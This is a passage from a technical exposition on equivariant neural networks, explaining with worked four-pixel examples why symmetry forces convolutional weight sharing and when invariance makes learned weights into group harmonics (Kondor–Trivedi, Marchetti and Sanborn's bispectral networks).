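The columns of $W$ are filters grouped in pairs, and $R$ rotates the two responses in each pair by some angle. Training looks for filters that let these rotations turn a patch $x$ into its transformed version $y$. Cohen and Welling trained 100 filters on 250,000 pairs of patches, each 16 pixels wide. Each $x$ was random noise, and $y$ was the same noise turned by a random angle that the model was not given. The learned filters were clean harmonics with up to 12 waves around the centre. The statistics of natural images cannot explain these filters, because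 noise contains no edges or objects.

The experiment is strong evidence that a symmetry can produce harmonic filters by itself, but only under favourable conditions. The model already assumed that the transformation acts by rotating pairs of responses, and its task was to relate an image to its rotated copy, not to classify images. The group also determines only how a filter varies around the centre. The filter can vary in any way with distance from the centre, as with the function $\tau$ above.

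Cohen and Welling (2014), in *Transformation Properties of Learned Visual Representations*, connected harmonics with the statistics of the data. Take one fixed pattern, apply a transformation chosen uniformly at random from the group, and write the result in terms of the group's irreps. They proved that the coefficients are then uncorrelated:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat x^{\,l}_m\,\hat x^{\,l'}_{m'}\big]=\delta_{ll'}\,\delta_{mm'}\,\frac{\lVert\hat\tau^{\,l}\rVert^2}{\dim l}.$$

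Here $l$ labels the irrep, $m$ labels the coordinate within it, and $\hat\tau^{\,l}$ is the part of the original pattern that belongs to that irrep. Each $\delta$ is 1 if its two indices are equal and 0 otherwise.

We can check this on the ring with the image $(5,1,0,0)$, whose coefficients of $h_1$ and $h_2$ are $5-i$ and $4$. After $n$ shifts they are $(5-i)(-i)^n$ and $4(-1)^n$. Multiplying the first by the complex conjugate of the second gives $4(5-i)\,i^n$, which sums to zero over the four shifts because $1+i-1-i=0$.

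A method that looks for uncorrelated features can find harmonics if the data are symmetric. It won't necessarily find them, because once we rescale the coefficients to equal variance, any rotation of them is uncorrelated too. Cohen and Welling also acknowledged that real data are not exactly symmetric, since upright faces, for example, are more common in photographs than upside-down ones. They therefore expected uncorrelated features to resemble harmonics only to the degree that the data are symmetric.

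When an object turns in depth, surfaces come into view that the previous image did not show, so no group of transformations of the image can describe the change. Cohen and Welling instead let the group of three-dimensional rotations act on a hidden description of the object, and trained a neural network to turn that description into an image. The training photographs showed toy animals, people and vehicles from directions 20 degrees apart, and the model could produce reasonable views from the angles in between.

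## Kondor and Trivedi: why an equivariant layer must be a convolution

Cohen and Welling showed that a layer is equivariant if it applies every transformed copy of its filters, but they did not show that every equivariant layer must work this way. If other kinds existed, a layer could respect a symmetry without sharing any weights, and symmetry would be a poor explanation of weight sharing. Kondor and Trivedi (2018), in *On the Generalization of Equivariance and Convolution in Neural Networks*, proved that no other kinds exist, under conditions that matter a good deal.

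Kondor and Trivedi's theorem concerns feed-forward networks, which are plain stacks of layers, each a linear map followed by a function such as the ReLU applied at every position. Such a network is equivariant to a group if and only if every linear map in it is a generalised convolution for that group. The "if" half is essentially Cohen and Welling's calculation. The "only if" half needs a new argument, which an example with four pixels can illustrate.

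### From sixteen weights to four, and then to three

A fully connected layer that turns one image on the ring into another has a separate weight $W_{ij}$ for each output pixel $i$ and input pixel $j$, or sixteen free weights in total. Equivariance requires that shifting the input by one place always shifts the output by one place.

Feed the layer an image that is 1 at pixel $j$ and 0 everywhere else. The output at pixel $i$ is then $W_{ij}$. If we shift the image, the 1 moves to pixel $j+1$, and the output at pixel $i+1$ is $W_{i+1,\,j+1}$. Equivariance requires the two numbers to be equal:

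$$W_{i+1,\,j+1}=W_{ij},$$

where the indices wrap around as before. Moving both indices along together never changes the weight, so the weight depends only on the difference $j-i$, and we can call it $w_{j-i}$. The layer therefore computes $y_i=\sum_j w_{j-i}\,x_j$, which is exactly the convolution on the ring. The table of weights has four wrapped diagonals with one value each, so sixteen free weights have become four.

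Next, require the output to flip whenever the image flips. The reflection sends pixel $i$ to $-i$, and the same argument gives $W_{-i,\,-j}=W_{ij}$, or $w_{-k}=w_k$. On the ring, $-1$ is the same as $3$, so $w_1=w_3$ and the table becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} a&b&c&b\\ b&a&b&c\\ c&b&a&b\\ b&c&b&a\end{pmatrix}.$$

Three free weights are left. The filter $(1,-1,0,0)$ no longer qualifies, but $(2,-1,0,-1)$ does. It turns $(5,1,0,0)$ into $(9,-3,-1,-5)$ and the mirrored image $(5,0,0,1)$ into $(9,-5,-1,-3)$, which is the first output mirrored.

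If the order of the pixels has no meaning, the group consists of all 24 permutations. The weight between two pixels can then depend only on whether they are the same pixel, which leaves two free weights and a filter of the form $(a,b,b,b)$.

The shifts determine only which weights are shared, but the reflections also limit the filter's shape, because it must be its own mirror image. Even then, any choice of $a$, $b$ and $c$ meets the requirement, including $(2,1,0,1)$, which blurs an image, and $(2,-1,0,-1)$, which sharpens contrasts.

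### Quotient spaces and double cosets

The general theorem covers layers whose neurons lie on a sphere, on a ring or on the group itself. In each case, the group can move any position to any other, which makes the set of positions a homogeneous space.

Let $H$ be the subgroup of transformations that leave a chosen origin in place. On the ring with its eight shifts and reflections, if the origin is pixel 0, only $e$ and $r$ leave it in place, so $H=\{e,r\}$. Exactly two elements carry pixel 0 to pixel $j$, namely $s^j$ and $s^jr$, and together they form a coset of $H$. The set of all cosets is the quotient space $G/H$. Here it has $8/2=4$ members, one for each pixel, so we can treat a function on the pixels as a function on $G/H$.

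The proof for any finite group follows the proof on the ring. Let $W(y,x)$ be the weight from input position $x$ to output position $y$. Feeding in a single 1, before and after a transformation $g$, shows that

$$W(gy,gx)=W(y,x)$$

for every $g$ in the group. Choose an origin $y_0$ among the output positions, and for each output position $y$ choose an element $g_y$ that carries $y_0$ to $y$. Then $W(y,x)=W(y_0,\,g_y^{-1}x)$. Writing $w(x)$ for $W(y_0,x)$, we get

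$$\text{output}(y)=\sum_x w(g_y^{-1}x)\,f(x).$$

The whole layer consists of one filter $w$ that the group moves around, which is what "generalised convolution" means.

The filter must also satisfy $w(kx)=w(x)$ for every $k$ in $K$, the subgroup that leaves the output origin $y_0$ in place, so it has equal values at any two input positions that $K$ carries into each other. The layer has one free weight for each set of positions that $K$ connects. These sets correspond to the double cosets $KgH$, each made up of all products $kgh$ with $g$ fixed, $k$ in $K$ and $h$ in $H$. The filter is thus a function on the set of double cosets, $K\backslash G/H$. Kondor and Trivedi put the inverse on the other factor in their formula, so they write the set as $H\backslash G/K$.

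| Group acting on the ring | The output has one value for each | Entries in the weight table | Free weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| shifts | pixel | 16 | 4 |
| shifts and reflections | pixel | 16 | 3 |
| all permutations | pixel | 16 | 2 |
| shifts and reflections | group element | 32 | 4 |
| shifts and reflections | image | 4 | 1 |

When the output has a value for each of the eight group elements, as in the first layer of a G-CNN, only $e$ leaves the output origin in place, so the filter keeps all four weights. A larger group therefore restricts the shape of a filter only if the output has too few values to hold a separate response for each transformed copy of the filter. When the output is a single number, the whole group leaves it in place, so all the weights must be equal and the layer can only add up the pixels.

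We can now state the theorem exactly. Let $G$ be a compact group. All finite groups are compact, and so are the rotations of a circle or a sphere. The shifts of an infinite plane are not, but Kondor and Trivedi note that the analysis still works for them with small modifications. Let the neurons of layer $\ell$ correspond to the points of a quotient space $G/H_\ell$. The network is equivariant, in the sense that a transformation of the input produces the corresponding transformation of the activations in every layer, if and only if each linear map has the form

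$$f_{\ell-1}\mapsto f_{\ell-1}*\chi_\ell,\qquad (f*\chi)(u)=\sum_{v\in G} f(uv^{-1})\,\chi(v),$$

with a filter $\chi_\ell$ that is a function on $H_{\ell-1}\backslash G/H_\ell$. For continuous groups an integral replaces the sum. With several channels, each value of the filter is a matrix.

### The same result in terms of harmonics

In terms of harmonics, convolution on the ring becomes multiplication. Take the filter $(1,-1,0,0)$, which turned $(5,1,0,0)$ into $(4,1,0,-5)$. The image's coefficient for $h_1$ is $5-i$, and the filter's is $1+i$. Because our layer slides the filter without flipping it, we multiply by the complex conjugate of the filter's coefficient:

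$$(5-i)(1-i)=4-6i.$$

Transforming the output $(4,1,0,-5)$ directly also gives $4-6i$.

For a general group, the Fourier transform has one matrix for each irrep $\rho$, $\hat f(\rho)=\sum_u f(u)\,\rho(u)$, and convolution multiplies these matrices:

$$\widehat{f*\chi}(\rho)=\hat f(\rho)\,\hat\chi(\rho).$$

Kondor and Trivedi prove the "only if" half of their theorem in Fourier space, using Schur's lemma. The lemma states that a linear map that commutes with a group's action is zero between different irreps and can only multiply by a number from an irrep to itself. An equivariant layer therefore treats each irrep separately. A group element $g$ acts on a function by multiplying each Fourier matrix on the left by $\rho(g)$. To commute with this action, the layer can multiply the matrix on the right by any matrix $B$, but on the left only by a number. So the layer must be $\hat f(\rho)\mapsto\hat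 f(\rho)B$, which is convolution with the filter whose Fourier matrix is $B$.

The harmonics also give the counts of free weights. Under shifts alone, each of the four harmonics has its own multiplier. Since the weights are real, the multiplier of $h_3$ is the complex conjugate of that of $h_1$, so the multipliers contain four real numbers: one for $h_0$, one for $h_2$ and two for $h_1$. Reflections join $h_1$ and $h_3$ into one irrep, so their multipliers must be equal, and hence real, which leaves three free weights.

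Quotient spaces force some entries of the Fourier matrices to be zero. For example, the Fourier matrix for the two-dimensional irrep of the eight-element group is two-by-two. For a function on the pixels, one column of this matrix is zero, and for a filter from pixels to pixels, at most one entry is nonzero.

Here the harmonics are coordinates for describing a layer. Unlike the claim of Marchetti and colleagues about invariant networks, the theorem does not require the weights to be harmonics. For example, $(1,-1,0,0)$ is a valid convolution filter, and it is a mixture of three harmonics.

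The separation into irreps also applies only to the linear part of a layer. On the ring, the cosine $(1,0,-1,0)$ contains only $h_1$ and $h_3$, but the ReLU turns it into $(1,0,0,0)$, which contains all four harmonics equally. Gibson, Tubbenhauer and Williamson (2024) study this mixing in general in *Equivariant Neural Networks and Piecewise Linear Representation Theory*. They decompose the layers of an equivariant network into irreps and show that the ReLU produces piecewise linear equivariant maps between them, including between different irreps, where Schur's lemma allows only the zero linear map.

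### Spheres and graphs

Kondor and Trivedi's examples show how tight the restrictions can become. In one, the data lie on a sphere, such as temperatures over the whole Earth, and the group is all three-dimensional rotations. With the north pole as the origin, the rotations that leave it in place are those around the vertical axis, so the sphere is the quotient of the full rotation group by this subgroup. If a layer turns one function on the sphere into another, its filter must be constant along each circle of latitude and can vary only with distance from the pole. It can respond to a spot or a ring, but not to an edge in a particular direction. To detect oriented edges, the layer needs an output with a value for every rotation, just as a G-CNN has a map for every orientation.

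The irreps of the rotation group have dimensions 1, 3, 5 and so on. For a function on the sphere, only the middle column of each Fourier matrix is nonzero, and it contains the coefficients of the spherical harmonics, the sphere's counterpart of sines and cosines. A filter from sphere to sphere is a single multiplier for each irrep. A spherical network published in the same year already used this Fourier form, but Kondor and Trivedi point out that its designers proved only that the network is equivariant, not the converse, that an equivariant network must be convolutional.

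Message-passing networks work on graphs, such as molecules, where the vertices are atoms and the edges are bonds. Each vertex has a label, which the network updates in rounds using the sum of the neighbours' labels. The numbering of the vertices is arbitrary, so the relevant group contains all permutations of the vertices. Kondor and Trivedi attach labels to sets of $k$ vertices, which represent the region that has sent information to a vertex after some rounds. A permutation preserves such a set if it shuffles the $k$ members among themselves and the other vertices among themselves. The sets of $k$ vertices therefore form a quotient space of the permutation group.

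Four vertices form six pairs, so a layer from pairs to pairs has 36 entries in its weight table. The weight between two pairs can depend only on how many vertices they share (none, one or two), which leaves three free weights. For sets of $k$ vertices, there are $k+1$ free weights, provided the graph has at least $2k$ vertices. This matches the $k+1$ multipliers that Kondor and Trivedi derive from the irreps. They call this a severe constraint, but it allows more than the usual practice of adding up the neighbours' labels.

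### Weights that can be equal and weights that must be

The idea that symmetry leads to equal weights is older than convolutional networks. In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, Minsky and Papert (1967) proved a group invariance theorem for the perceptron, an early learning machine that computes a weighted sum of simple yes-or-no features of a picture and compares it with a threshold. The theorem became a central tool of their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Suppose the correct answer stays the same under a finite group of permutations of the input points, the group maps features to features, and some choice of weights gives the correct answer. Then another choice gives the same answers with equal weights for any two features that the group maps to each other.

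The proof averages over the transformations. A picture and all its transformed copies have the same answer, so the perceptron's weighted total lies on the same side of the threshold for each. Adding up these inequalities produces a new perceptron that still gives the right answers and has equal weights within each class.

A perceptron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, can detect whether at least one input is 1 with the rule $x_1+3x_2>0.5$. Swapping the inputs never changes the output, although the weights are 1 and 3. Averaging the two weights gives the rule $2x_1+2x_2>0.5$, which has the same outputs.

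Minsky and Papert thus proved that an invariant perceptron's weights can be made equal, but not that they must already be equal. Kondor and Trivedi reach the stronger conclusion because they impose a stronger condition. If the sum $\alpha x_1+\beta x_2$ itself must stay the same when the inputs are swapped, for all input values, then $\alpha=\beta$. A perceptron's sum only has to be on the right side of the threshold, so its weights can be unequal. An image classifier that always gives a photograph and its mirror image the same label has similar freedom in its weights.

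Minsky and Papert used the theorem to find out what perceptrons cannot do. If the group can carry any input point to any other, a perceptron that uses single points as features can only check whether the number of points in the figure is above or below some limit. To decide whether that number is odd, a perceptron needs at least one feature that depends on every point.

Shawe-Taylor (1989), in *Building symmetries into feedforward networks*, extended the theorem to networks with several layers. If the group's action on the inputs extends to all the network's neurons, giving equal weights to equivalent connections guarantees an invariant output. He trained such a network to recognise graphs regardless of how their vertices are numbered. Shawe-Taylor (1993), in *Symmetries and Discriminability in Feedforward Network Architectures*, characterised the pairs of inputs that these networks can distinguish.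 Wood and Shawe-Taylor (1996), in *Representation Theory and Invariant Neural Networks*, studied which nonlinear functions are compatible with which actions of a finite group.

A layer's symmetry can also be read from its sharing pattern. *Equivariance Through Parameter-Sharing* (Ravanbakhsh, Schneider and Póczos, 2017) draws a layer as a graph with a line from each input to each output, and gives two lines the same colour if they share a weight. If different colours have different weights, the layer is equivariant to exactly those permutations of inputs and outputs that preserve all the colours. The theorem covers permutation groups and strictly monotonic nonlinearities, a condition that excludes the ReLU. On the ring, a layer with a general filter $(a,b,c,d)$ is equivariant only to the four shifts. With $(a,b,c,b)$ it is equivariant to all eight shifts and reflections, and with $(a,b,b,b)$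 to all 24 permutations.

Kondor and Trivedi's theorem covers features that only move when the input moves. Some features must also turn, like an arrow showing wind direction on a map when the map is rotated. In 2019, Cohen, Geiger and Weiler extended the result to such features, which they call fields, in *A General Theory of Equivariant CNNs on Homogeneous Spaces*. Their proof starts from the same step as ours, that the weight between two positions cannot change when the group moves both. They write that the results would not surprise a professional mathematician, and credit George Mackey with proving essentially the same results decades earlier in a more abstract form.

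Fields let us require each output value to change sign when the image flips, as well as move to its mirrored position. On the ring, the condition $w_{-k}=w_k$ then becomes $w_{-k}=-w_k$, so $w_0$ and $w_2$ must be zero and the filter has the form $(0,b,0,-b)$. This is a small edge detector with one free weight, its strength. Symmetry nearly determines the filter's shape here only because the ring is so small. On a ring of 100 pixels, the same condition leaves 49 free weights. The group also doesn't determine whether the feature should change sign, so someone has to choose that.

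### Symmetric in every layer, or only from end to end

The theorem requires the group to act on the neurons of every layer. We can observe much less of a trained network's symmetry from its inputs and outputs alone. A classifier that gives the same output for every image and its mirror image is invariant from end to end, but its hidden activations need not change in any regular way when the image is flipped.

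Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, call a network layerwise equivariant if some choice of group actions on the hidden layers makes every layer equivariant. They give an example of a network that is equivariant as a whole but not layerwise. Its first layer has one neuron, which copies the first of two inputs, and its second layer multiplies the result by zero. The output is always zero, so swapping the inputs never changes it. But the first layer is not equivariant, because no action on its single neuron can turn a copy of the first input into a copy of the second. Replacing the first layer's weights with zeros makes every layer equivariant without changing the network's output.

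They also describe a more realistic case, in which every image in a collection contains some important feature in several orientations. A network that detects the feature in only one orientation can still be invariant on these images. With few neurons, it can do better than a layerwise equivariant network, which must use neurons for every orientation.

Bökman and Kahl prove that end-to-end symmetry does force symmetric layers in two-layer ReLU networks with square, invertible weight matrices. The group must then act on the hidden neurons by reordering them and multiplying them by positive factors, because no other invertible linear maps are compatible with the ReLU.

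Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, prove a much more general theorem. They assume that the weights are identifiable, which means that two sets of weights compute the same function only if they differ by a symmetry of the hidden layers, such as a reordering of the neurons. The argument is short for a network $f$ that is invariant to mirroring. Let $W_1$ be its first-layer weight matrix, with one filter in each row, and let $M$ be the matrix that mirrors an image. Applying the network to mirrored images is the same as replacing $W_1$ with $W_1M$. Because the network is invariant, both sets of weights compute the same function. If the weights are identifiable and the only hidden symmetries are reorderings, there must be a permutation matrix $P$ such that

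$$W_1M=PW_1.$$

The mirrored filters are therefore the original filters in a different order, so each filter either is its own mirror image or has a mirrored partner in the same layer. This filter family follows from the invariance of the whole network, without anyone building it into the design. The invariance does not determine the shape of the filters.

Identifiability is the weak point when the argument is applied to image networks. Mathematicians have proved it for networks with certain smooth nonlinearities, including the hyperbolic tangent, for which the hidden symmetries also include changes of sign. For deep ReLU networks, they have only partial results. One obstacle is that $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=x$, so a pair of neurons can pass a signal on unchanged. The theorem also does not account for neurons that contribute nothing to the output, as in Bökman and Kahl's example.

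Shahverdi and colleagues do not cover skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the next few layers and are standard in modern image networks such as ResNet. With skip connections, a network can be invariant even if its individual layers are not equivariant. *Densely Connected G-invariant Deep Neural Networks with Signed Permutation Representations* (2023) constructs such networks, in which the symmetry ties together the weights of different layers.

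### Hidden layers and the choice of filter

Even for a layerwise equivariant network, applying Kondor and Trivedi's theorem requires knowing how the group acts on each hidden layer. For shifts, the convolutional design determines this action, since every feature map is a copy of the pixel grid. Under mirroring, each channel may correspond to itself or to another channel. The theorem holds in either case and does not predict which arrangement a trained network will have. Shahverdi and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own theorem, which guarantees that some action exists but does not identify it.

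Some sets of neurons do not form a single quotient space. One example, which Kondor and Trivedi mention, is the table of connections between the vertices of a graph. Renumbering the vertices never moves a diagonal entry, which links a vertex to itself, off the diagonal. One can split such a table into parts and apply the theorem to each. Portilheiro (2022), in *A tradeoff between universality of equivariant models and learnability of symmetries*, generalises the theorem to spaces of this kind. He also notes that the theorem does not establish whether convolutional networks can approximate every equivariant function.

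The theorem does not involve training either. A designer who uses it starts from a known group and works out which weights to share. *Equivariance Discovery by Learned Parameter-Sharing* (2022) instead tries to learn the sharing pattern from data. Experiments are needed to determine whether ordinary training leads to equivariant layers.

Among networks with the same group and the same sharing pattern, the values in the filter can make a large difference. Petersen and Sepliarskaia (2022), in *VC dimensions of group convolutional neural networks*, studied a very small classifier, which applies one group convolution and a ReLU, sums over the group and answers yes or no. They fixed the filter in advance, so only two numbers remained adjustable, a bias before the ReLU and the final threshold. The VC dimension measures how flexible a classifier is. It is the largest number of inputs to which the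 classifier can assign every possible combination of answers. For a group with $n$ elements, a suitable filter gives a VC dimension of at least

$$\log_2 n-2\log_2\log_2 n-4.$$

With about a million group elements, this is just over seven, so the classifier can label some set of seven images in all 128 possible ways by adjusting only two numbers. For infinite groups, a suitable filter makes the VC dimension arbitrarily large. A filter of zeros has the same sharing pattern and is also equivariant, but it makes the classifier give every image the same answer.

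## Sanborn and colleagues: why an invariant network should learn Fourier features

Kondor and Trivedi's theorem does not specify the values inside a filter. Sophia Sanborn and her co-authors argue that invariance can determine those values too. In her talk *Symmetry and Universality*, Sanborn says that harmonics are the features that must emerge.

*Harmonics of Learning*, by Marchetti and colleagues, proves a narrower claim than the one in the talk. If a network of a certain kind is invariant to a finite group, however it became so, then its weights are harmonics of the group, up to a constant factor for each neuron. Universality would follow because a group has only one set of harmonics. The group of shifts on a ring of four pixels has four, so the weights of any two such networks that are invariant to shifts would have to come from the same four.

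Christopher Hillar, a co-author, earlier worked on uniqueness theorems for sparse coding. Those theorems give conditions under which a network must recover the patterns that generated its data, so the statistics of the data determine what it learns. The newer argument does not use those statistics, so it would apply equally to photographs and random noise.

### One neuron on a ring

The simplest case of the theorem has a short proof. Take a ring of $d$ pixels and one neuron with complex weights $W_0,\dots,W_{d-1}$, not all zero. The neuron computes $Wx=\sum_j W_jx_j$ and outputs only the size of the result, $|Wx|$. Suppose that shifting the input never changes this output, for any complex input $x$.

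Shifting the input by one pixel has the same effect as shifting the weights the other way:

$$\sum_j W_j\,x_{j-1}=\sum_j W_{j+1}\,x_j.$$

So the original weights and the shifted weights give responses of the same size to every input. In particular, whenever one gives zero, so does the other. The inputs to which a neuron gives zero determine its weights up to a factor, so there must be a complex number $c$ with

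$$W_{j+1}=c\,W_j\quad\text{for every } j.$$

Since the two responses always have the same size, $|c|=1$. Such a number is called a phase, because multiplying by it changes the angle of a complex number but not its size. After $d$ steps round the ring we are back at the first weight, so $c^d=1$. The only solutions are $c=e^{2\pi ik/d}$ for a whole number $k$, and therefore

$$W_j=W_0\,e^{2\pi ikj/d}.$$

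The weights are the harmonic $h_k$ multiplied by a constant, but the argument doesn't determine $k$. When Marchetti and colleagues apply their theorem to logistic regression with complex weights, they write the formula only for $k=1$, but any frequency is possible, including $k=0$, for which the neuron measures total brightness.

A localised filter cannot satisfy the assumption. For example, the weights $(1,-1,0,0)$ give 4 for the image $(5,1,0,0)$ and $-5$ for its shift $(0,5,1,0)$, and these outputs differ in absolute value.

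The proof depends on complex numbers. If the weights must be real, $c$ can only be $1$ or $-1$, so a single neuron can have only uniform weights or, on a ring with an even number of pixels, weights that alternate in sign. Any other frequency requires two real neurons, one with cosine weights and one with sine weights.

The inputs must be complex as well, and photographs are not. The weights $(1,i,1,i)$ on the four-pixel ring show why this matters. For a real image,

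$$|Wx|^2=(x_0+x_2)^2+(x_1+x_3)^2,$$

and a shift only swaps the two brackets. The neuron is invariant on all real images, but its weights are a mixture of $h_0$ and $h_2$ and not a harmonic. With real inputs, the shifted weights can also equal a phase times the complex conjugate of the original weights, which the proof above excludes. On a ring, however, the only additional patterns this allows are those that alternate between two numbers of equal size, so the conclusion nearly survives.

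### The general theorem and its conditions

For a general finite group $G$, the input has one complex value $x_g$ for each group element $g$. Neuron $i$ has a $d_i \times d_i$ weight matrix $W_i(g)$ for each $g$, instead of a single weight. If $G$ is commutative, every $d_i$ is 1 and the weights are ordinary complex numbers. The theorem, the tenth numbered result in the paper, has three conditions.

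The network must have what Marchetti and colleagues call unitary symmetries. This means that if two settings of the weights make the network compute the same function, and each neuron's weights have the same overall size in both, then the settings differ only by a unitary matrix for each neuron, $W_i=U_iW_i'$. A unitary matrix preserves lengths, and a one-by-one unitary matrix is a phase.

The network must compute the same function when the group acts on its weights. For all the networks in the paper, this follows from invariance to transformations of the input, because transforming the input by $g$ has the same effect as transforming the weights by $g^{-1}$, as on the ring.

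Finally, the matrices $W_i(g)$ of each neuron must span the whole space of $d_i$ by $d_i$ matrices. For one-dimensional neurons, this only means that the weights are not all zero. In general, it requires that $d_i^2\le|G|$, where $|G|$ is the number of elements in the group.

Under these conditions, each neuron has an irrep $\rho_i$ and a fixed matrix $W_i'$ such that

$$W_i(g)=W_i'\,\rho_i(g)^\dagger\quad\text{for every } g,$$

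where $\dagger$ denotes the conjugate transpose.

The proof generalises the argument for one neuron. Transforming the weights by $g$ changes neither the network's function nor the size of any neuron's weights, so by the first condition it amounts to multiplying $W_i$ by some unitary matrix $\rho_i(g)$. Transforming by $h$ and then by $g$ is the same as transforming by $gh$. Since the neuron's weights span all matrices, it follows that $\rho_i(gh)=\rho_i(g)\rho_i(h)$, so the matrices $\rho_i(g)$ form a representation. This representation is irreducible, because if it preserved a smaller nonzero subspace, the weights could not span all matrices.

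A neuron with a two-by-two matrix for each of the eight shifts and reflections of the ring has $8\times4=32$ complex weights. If the neuron uses the two-dimensional irrep, the theorem leaves only the four entries of $W_i'$ free. If $W_i'$ is the identity matrix, the weights are the conjugate transposes of the matrices that describe how the group acts on the plane of $h_1$ and $h_3$.

The theorem applies to each neuron separately, so every neuron in a layer could have the same harmonic. For example, four neurons on the ring could all measure total brightness. Marchetti and colleagues rule this out by adding the condition that the weights are orthogonal, $W^\dagger W=|G|\,I$. They show as a corollary that each irrep then occurs exactly once, and the whole layer is the Fourier transform of the group, up to one fixed matrix per neuron. Orthogonality doesn't follow from invariance, so it has to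 come from the design or the training objective.

Several kinds of single neurons have unitary symmetries, including the neuron that outputs $|Wx|^2$, which Adelson and Bergen used in their 1985 model of motion perception. More generally, a neuron has unitary symmetries if its nonlinear function maps zero to a different value than all nearby numbers. A sigmoid or a leaky ReLU applied to $|Wx|$ meets this condition. An ordinary ReLU applied to the real part of $Wx$ does not, because it maps half of all complex numbers to zero.

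Images are not quite signals on a group either, because quarter turns move pixels only within separate sets of four. Each set is a copy of the group, and Marchetti and colleagues extend their results by treating the copies separately. The proof for one neuron still shows that a rotation multiplies all the weights by the same phase, so the neuron has the same frequency around the centre in every set, though its strength and offset can differ between sets. As in Cohen and Welling's experiment with rotated noise, symmetry determines how the filter varies around the centre but not how it varies with distance from the centre.

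A pixel at the centre doesn't move, so its weight must be zero unless the frequency is zero. Marchetti and colleagues expect that their general results can be adapted to such fixed points, but have not worked out how.

### Bispectral networks

The theorem grew out of an experiment in *Bispectral Neural Networks*, in which Sanborn, Shewmake and colleagues (2022) designed a network that could learn an unknown group from data and found harmonics in its trained weights.

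Their starting point was a weakness of the most familiar shift-invariant description of a signal, the power spectrum, which consists of the squared sizes of its Fourier coefficients. On the ring, $(5,1,0,0)$ and its mirror image $(5,0,0,1)$ both have the power spectrum $36, 26, 16, 26$, although no shift turns one into the other. The bispectrum retains more information by multiplying three coefficients:

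$$B_{k,l}=\hat x_k\,\hat x_l\,\overline{\hat x_{k+l}}.$$

A shift by one pixel multiplies the three factors by $(-i)^k$, $(-i)^l$ and the conjugate of $(-i)^{k+l}$. The product of these multipliers is 1, so the bispectrum is invariant. For $k=l=1$ it is $(5-i)^2\cdot4=96-40i$ for the first image and $96+40i$ for the mirror image. If none of a signal's Fourier coefficients is zero, its bispectrum determines the signal except for its position.

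The network's only trainable part is a complex weight matrix $W$. The network applies two rows of $W$ to the input to get two factors. To get the third, it multiplies those rows together entry by entry and applies the result to the input. If the rows are harmonics, this gives exactly the bispectrum, because the product of two harmonics is another harmonic (for example, $h_1h_2=h_3$).

Sanborn and colleagues labelled which training images were transformed copies of one another, but did not specify the transformations. One term of the loss function penalised differences between the network's outputs for copies of the same image. The other penalised errors in reconstructing the image from the responses of $W$, to keep the network from becoming invariant by mapping all images to one point.

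They trained the network on 100 patches of natural photographs, each 16 pixels wide. In one dataset, every patch appeared in all 256 positions, wrapping around at the edges. In the other, each patch appeared at a random 30 per cent of the 360 whole-degree angles. With shifts, the rows of $W$ converged to the two-dimensional waves of the ordinary Fourier transform. With rotations, they came to resemble disk harmonics, which are waves around a centre. The outputs also stayed constant when the researchers shifted or rotated handwritten digits, which were not in the training data.

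The network was trained on photographs, but its filters were waves that covered the whole patch, not localised like Gabor filters. So in this network the symmetry of the data, rather than the statistics of natural images, determined the shape of the filters. But Sanborn and colleagues had deliberately built in the form of a solution they knew existed. They suspect that harmonics are the only weights with which this triple-product structure can be invariant. Ordinary image networks do not contain such triple products.

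As a practical test, they trained a small ordinary network to classify rotated MNIST digits from the rotation model's outputs, and it reached 98.1 per cent accuracy. Three networks with the rotations wholly or partly built in reached 98.3 to 99.3 per cent.

The bispectral network's invariance was also more specific to rotation. Sanborn and colleagues started from images of random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network's output matched its output for a particular digit. Every noise image turned into a rotated copy of that digit. When they did the same with two of the competing networks, E2CNN and Augerino, they found many noisy or unrelated images that produced the same output as the digit. Those networks were also invariant to many unintended changes.

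### Reading the group from the weights

If the weights are the Fourier transform of a group, one can work out the group from them. On the ring, let $W(g)$ be the list of weights that the four neurons have at pixel $g$, scaled so that all the weights at pixel 0 are 1. Then

$$W(1)=(1,-i,-1,i),\qquad W(2)=(1,-1,1,-1),$$

and multiplying these entry by entry gives $(1,i,-1,-i)$, which is $W(3)$. So a shift by one and a shift by two together make a shift by three. Repeating this for every pair of elements gives the whole multiplication table.

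Sanborn and colleagues tested a version of this method on all three commutative groups with eight elements: a ring of eight, a ring of four combined with a ring of two, and three rings of two combined. For each group, they trained on 100 random signals and all their transformed copies. The method recovered all three tables exactly.

Marchetti and colleagues extended the method to groups in which order matters. They trained the network on pairs of random complex signals, the second a transformed copy of the first, again without identifying the transformation. The network computed a matrix version of the power spectrum, and the loss function rewarded invariance and orthogonal weights. They recovered the correct tables for the cyclic group $C_6$ (the shifts of a ring of six), $C_2\times C_2\times C_2$ (the three rings of two) and $D_3$ (the six rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle).

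They then added random noise to the second signal of each pair and trained 20 networks at each noise level. Most runs recovered the correct table until the noise reached about half the standard deviation of the signal. Beyond a critical level, the success rate quickly fell to zero.

This tolerance to noise agrees with another of their theorems, which covers networks that are only approximately invariant. Let $L$ be the largest deviation of any entry of $W^\dagger W$ from its value for orthogonal weights. The method gives the correct table if $L\le|G|/2$ and the network is so nearly invariant that every transformed $W_i$ must lie within a distance of

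$$\frac{\sqrt{\tfrac12-\tfrac{L}{|G|}}}{\sqrt{|G|+L}+1}$$

of a unitary multiple of $W_i$. For $C_6$ with exactly orthogonal weights, the distance is about 0.205, or 8 per cent of the length of a neuron's weight vector, which is $\sqrt6$. For a commutative group with 100 elements it is 0.064, which is only 0.6 per cent of the length. The guarantee therefore weakens quickly for larger groups, although a network outside these bounds may still give the right table.

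Because the signals were random noise, these experiments are good evidence that symmetry alone can produce harmonics. But they test the theorem under the conditions it assumes, since the loss function directly rewarded both invariance and orthogonality. The loss used to train an object classifier does not directly reward either one.

### Two invariant networks with different weights

Marchetti and colleagues also apply their theory to deep networks, the step that matters most for image models. They write such a network as $\chi(\sigma(Wx))$, where $W$ is the first layer, $\sigma$ is a function applied to each neuron and $\chi$ is all the later layers. The first layer must be complex, with orthogonal rows. The function $\sigma$ must be smooth and curved at zero in a suitable sense, as $|z|^2$ is. For inputs close to zero, the later layers must reduce to a weighted sum $a_1z_1+a_2z_2+\dots$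 plus a constant, with distinct, nonzero coefficients $a_i$.

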